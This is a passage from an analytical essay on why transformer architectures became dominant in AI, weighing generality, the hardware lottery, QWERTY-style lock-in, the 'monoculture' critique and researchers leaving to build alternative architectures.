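| Generality led to adoption | People choose transformers for their range, even where a specialised design works as well |
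| Adoption produced the record of generality | Rivals do about as well once they get the same effort |
| Parallel hardware favoured transformers in every field | Other designs that suit the chips do well too, and designs that work step by step lose even if they learn well |
| Transformers learned language better, and other fields followed | The advantage in language remains when one ignores speed, and other fields borrow from language models |

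For language, the best-supported explanation for the transformer's adoption is that it learns better, since its large gain over the LSTM doesn't depend on parallel hardware. Results from 2017 also suggest that suiting parallel hardware wasn't enough. ConvS2S, the best-known convolutional translator of the time, could process all positions at once during training, like a transformer. It scored 25.2 on translation into German, while the smaller transformer scored 27.3 with about a third of the computation. Vaswani and colleagues estimated computation from training time and chip speed, so their figures include any time when the chips were underused.

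Hardware better explains why researchers wanted to move away from recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues list three earlier designs, all convolutional, that tried to reduce step-by-step computation. The share of language papers whose methods relied on recurrence peaked at 61% in early 2016, more than a year before the transformer paper. (This share is higher than the 43% above because it excludes papers to which the question doesn't apply.) Ustyuzhanin and colleagues treat this peak as an early warning of the change, but their warning is triggered by unusually high reliance on recurrence. It therefore came when recurrence was most popular, and it did not indicate what would replace it.

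Outside language, much of the transformer's success could come from how often people have tried it. Suppose each serious attempt to use either of two designs in a new field has a 30% chance of success. If researchers try one design five times and the other once in each of ten fields, the first will succeed at least once in about eight fields and the second in about three, even though neither is more general. Real attempts have been similarly uneven. Rival designs that researchers seriously tried have matched transformers at recognising images and come close to them in forecasting.

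The list of successes may be so long because more people tried transformers than other designs, but the successes are real. Transformers can be trained on proteins, tables and sound, and a design with very narrow assumptions would have failed in some of these fields however many people tried it. Nobody knows how many other designs would have worked in all of them.

The best evidence that generality itself attracted people is that they chose transformers for images even though convolutional networks worked about as well. "An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words", which introduced the Vision Transformer, kept the language design almost unchanged and listed the reuse of its efficient code as one advantage. This advantage depended on generality, because the code would have been useless for images if the design had worked only on text. It also depended on the transformer's earlier success in language, because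 an equally general design with no users in 2020 would not have had such good code.

### The hardware lottery

"The Hardware Lottery" (Hooker, 2020) describes how an idea can win because it suits the available software and chips, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. Suppose one design needs 100 units of computation to learn a task and uses half of a chip's capacity, while another needs only 60 units but uses a tenth of the capacity. The first finishes in 200 units of time and the second in 600. A laboratory that pays for chips by the hour will choose the first, even though the second needs less computation.

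An architecture can benefit from hardware that wasn't designed for it, as the transformer did with Google's TPUs. Google was well into work on its first TPU for training by May 2016, a year before the transformer paper. At the time, multilayer perceptrons and recurrent networks made up 90% of the load on its existing chips. According to a 2026 paper by Jouppi and colleagues, every training TPU up to Ironwood, from 2025, has kept the same basic layout. At its centre is a grid of circuits that multiplies matrices, an operation almost every neural network needs. The transformer happened to consist mostly of large matrix multiplications that can run in parallel.

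LSTMs also multiply matrices and ran on the same chips as transformers, but they couldn't process a text in parallel. Recurrent layers have returned in today's hybrids in designs that can, which removes the LSTM's main disadvantage on these chips.

Hardware has had less effect on the choice between transformers and convolutional networks, because both run well on GPUs and TPUs. It determines that choice only when the two perform almost equally well, as Smith and colleagues found they do on images.

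Hooker warned that specialised chips make it increasingly hard to pursue unconventional research ideas. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies this to transformers, suggesting that chips optimised for them could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token. Text diffusion is an awkward example because it is a way of generating text rather than an architecture, and it can itself use a transformer. A better example would be a design that needs irregular memory access or performs most of its computations in sequence.

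*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also shape hardware, for example by writing algorithms for features that chips are only beginning to offer. Google has done some of this for transformers. It built one part of the TPU, the SparseCore, for recommendation models, and later used it to help coordinate transformer training across many chips. The chips available in 2017 happened to suit transformers, but some of the fit between transformers and hardware is now a result of their popularity.

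### Lock-in

Economists have a more general theory of how an early lead can last. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David illustrated it with the QWERTY keyboard. Typists learned the layout because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. David argued that this kept QWERTY in use even though better layouts existed. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that any other layout was much better. The same difficulty comes up with transformers, because showing that people are stuck with an inferior design requires showing that a better one exists.

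In Brian Arthur's 1989 model, people with different tastes choose between two technologies one after another, and each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. Suppose half of all engineers get a value of 10 from transformers and 8 from recurrent networks, the other half get the reverse, and every earlier adopter of a design adds 0.1 to its value. Once transformers lead by more than 20 adopters, even the engineers who would otherwise prefer recurrent networks do better with a transformer, so everyone chooses transformers from then on. If engineers arrive in random order, chance determines which design gets that far ahead first, and Arthur showed that the winner can be the one that would have been worse in the long run.

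Each adopter of an AI architecture makes it more valuable to others, mostly by writing software for it. In 2022, for example, Tri Dao and colleagues released FlashAttention, a program that calculates ordinary attention in small blocks so the chip spends less time moving numbers in and out of its main memory. It produces the same results faster, and anyone who trains a transformer can use it for free. A new kind of layer may look slow until someone writes a similar program for it.

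Shared libraries have a similar effect. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that the most common library there is "transformers". Engineers can use it to load, adapt and publish a model with little new code. But the library also supports convolutional networks and Mamba, so it helps rival architectures too, and its name makes the transformer architecture look more dominant than it is.

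A laboratory may keep a familiar design even when a new one is probably better, because failed experiments are expensive. For example, a new architecture that cut the cost of a $100 million training run by 10% would save $10 million. If it also had a one-in-five chance of failing and wasting the whole run, the expected loss would be $20 million, twice the saving. Small experiments reduce this risk but can't remove it, because a design that works at a billion weights may fail at a trillion. Rush made much the same point about the years of planning behind a large model.

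Lock-in would be hard to detect. The clearest sign would be a design that people know is better but don't use, and if nobody trains rivals at full size, nobody finds out that they are better. The history of the LSTM is a reason to doubt that lock-in is very strong. Recurrent networks had the users, software and products in 2016, but within about six years they had almost disappeared from Google's training work. An early lead evidently doesn't protect a design from a rival many times more efficient, though it might protect transformers from one that is 20% better, especially since companies have invested far more in transformers than anyone had in LSTMs.

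### The monoculture argument

Seol uses the hardware lottery and lock-in to argue against the transformer's dominance. Transformers ran well on GPUs, so they attracted more experiments, better tools and more investment, which made them run better still. Over time, Seol argues, people mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Engineers stopped asking what kind of computation sound or vision needs and instead asked how to turn each into tokens. If all systems have the same structure, they may also share the same blind spots.

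Seol doesn't accept mixture-of-experts models as an exception. The experts learn different weights, but they all have the same small feed-forward design. Seol's example of a neglected alternative is Loihi, a chip whose artificial neurons stay inactive until a signal arrives. Most neurons in the brain are likewise inactive at any moment, which saves energy.

Seol says that the hardware lottery neither makes the transformer scientifically empty nor shows that the alternatives are superior, and doesn't claim that chips like Loihi currently outperform GPUs on large models. The remaining claim is about missed opportunities, and it is plausible but hard to measure.

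Seol's favourite example, the convolutional network, causes a problem for the account. Seol considers it the last architecture that got structure right, yet its breakthrough in 2012 also depended on GPUs. A preference for GPUs can explain why researchers neglected designs like Loihi's, but not why many of them moved from convolutional networks to transformers, since convolutional networks already suited the hardware. Explaining that move requires the transformer's success in language or the convenience of using one design for everything.

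Large companies such as NVIDIA and Alibaba have also paid to train hybrids, so the field is not a strict monoculture. Dao, whose program made attention faster, also helped design Mamba, which came with its own tuned code. Switching costs are therefore not high enough to stop a company that expects to save a lot of memory on long texts.

The way these companies adopted the rivals still fits a milder form of lock-in. They replaced some of the attention layers but kept the feed-forward networks, tokens and training methods, so most of their existing software still worked. A rival that fits into a transformer is much easier to adopt than one that requires starting again. But companies would probably also have combined the layers if nothing were locked in and each kind were good at a different job, and the recall experiments suggest that this is at least partly true. The hybrids are therefore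 evidence against strong lock-in, but they can't settle whether the milder form exists.

### Insiders who want something else

Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors and now chief technology officer of Sakana AI, told a TED AI conference in October 2025 that he was sick of transformers and would spend far less time on them. He argued that the influx of money and talent into AI had narrowed research, because investors want returns and researchers worry that competitors will publish first. He compared this with the years before 2017, when many people were making small improvements to recurrent networks. The transformer soon made those improvements irrelevant.

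Others have left large laboratories to look for a replacement. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and Rohan Anil, a leader of pretraining for Google's Gemini, founded a company called Core Automation. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes their reasons. Tworek once expected large-scale reinforcement learning to be the last missing piece of artificial general intelligence (AGI), and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive in 2025. He now thinks the main problem is that models stop learning once people start using them. A model can take in new information from its context window, but only temporarily, and retraining it on new data can damage what it has already learned. He wants an architecture with a built-in way to learn from experience.

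Anil complains that a transformer has too few sequential steps of computation, usually a few dozen to about a hundred layers. He regards chain of thought as a patch because the model has to write out one token after another to get more steps, which is slow and takes a lot of compute. His complaint agrees with the theoretical results on what a transformer can compute before it writes anything, though those results don't show that a different architecture would need less compute.

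All three know from experience how laboratories choose what to work on, so their account of incentives deserves some weight. But their companies benefit if people believe the transformer is nearing its limits. Tworek and Anil mostly describe abilities that current models lack, and models could lack them even if the transformer was the best choice available in 2017 and still is. None of the three has yet produced a design that replaces it in leading models. If experienced researchers can leave to start companies devoted to new architectures, the field isn't completely closed to such designs.

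Core Automation's plans are also less radical than its founders' criticism. The founders say the next architecture need not discard the transformer entirely, and Anil considers a design worthless in practice if it can't run efficiently on real hardware. He therefore intends to design within the constraint that Hooker warned about.

Tworek even gives a pluralist's reason for wanting a new architecture. He suspects that the brain has no single learning algorithm, because learning to kick a ball takes repeated trial and error, while people can learn mathematics by reading and thinking. But he wants one system that can learn in both ways, not a separate model for each.
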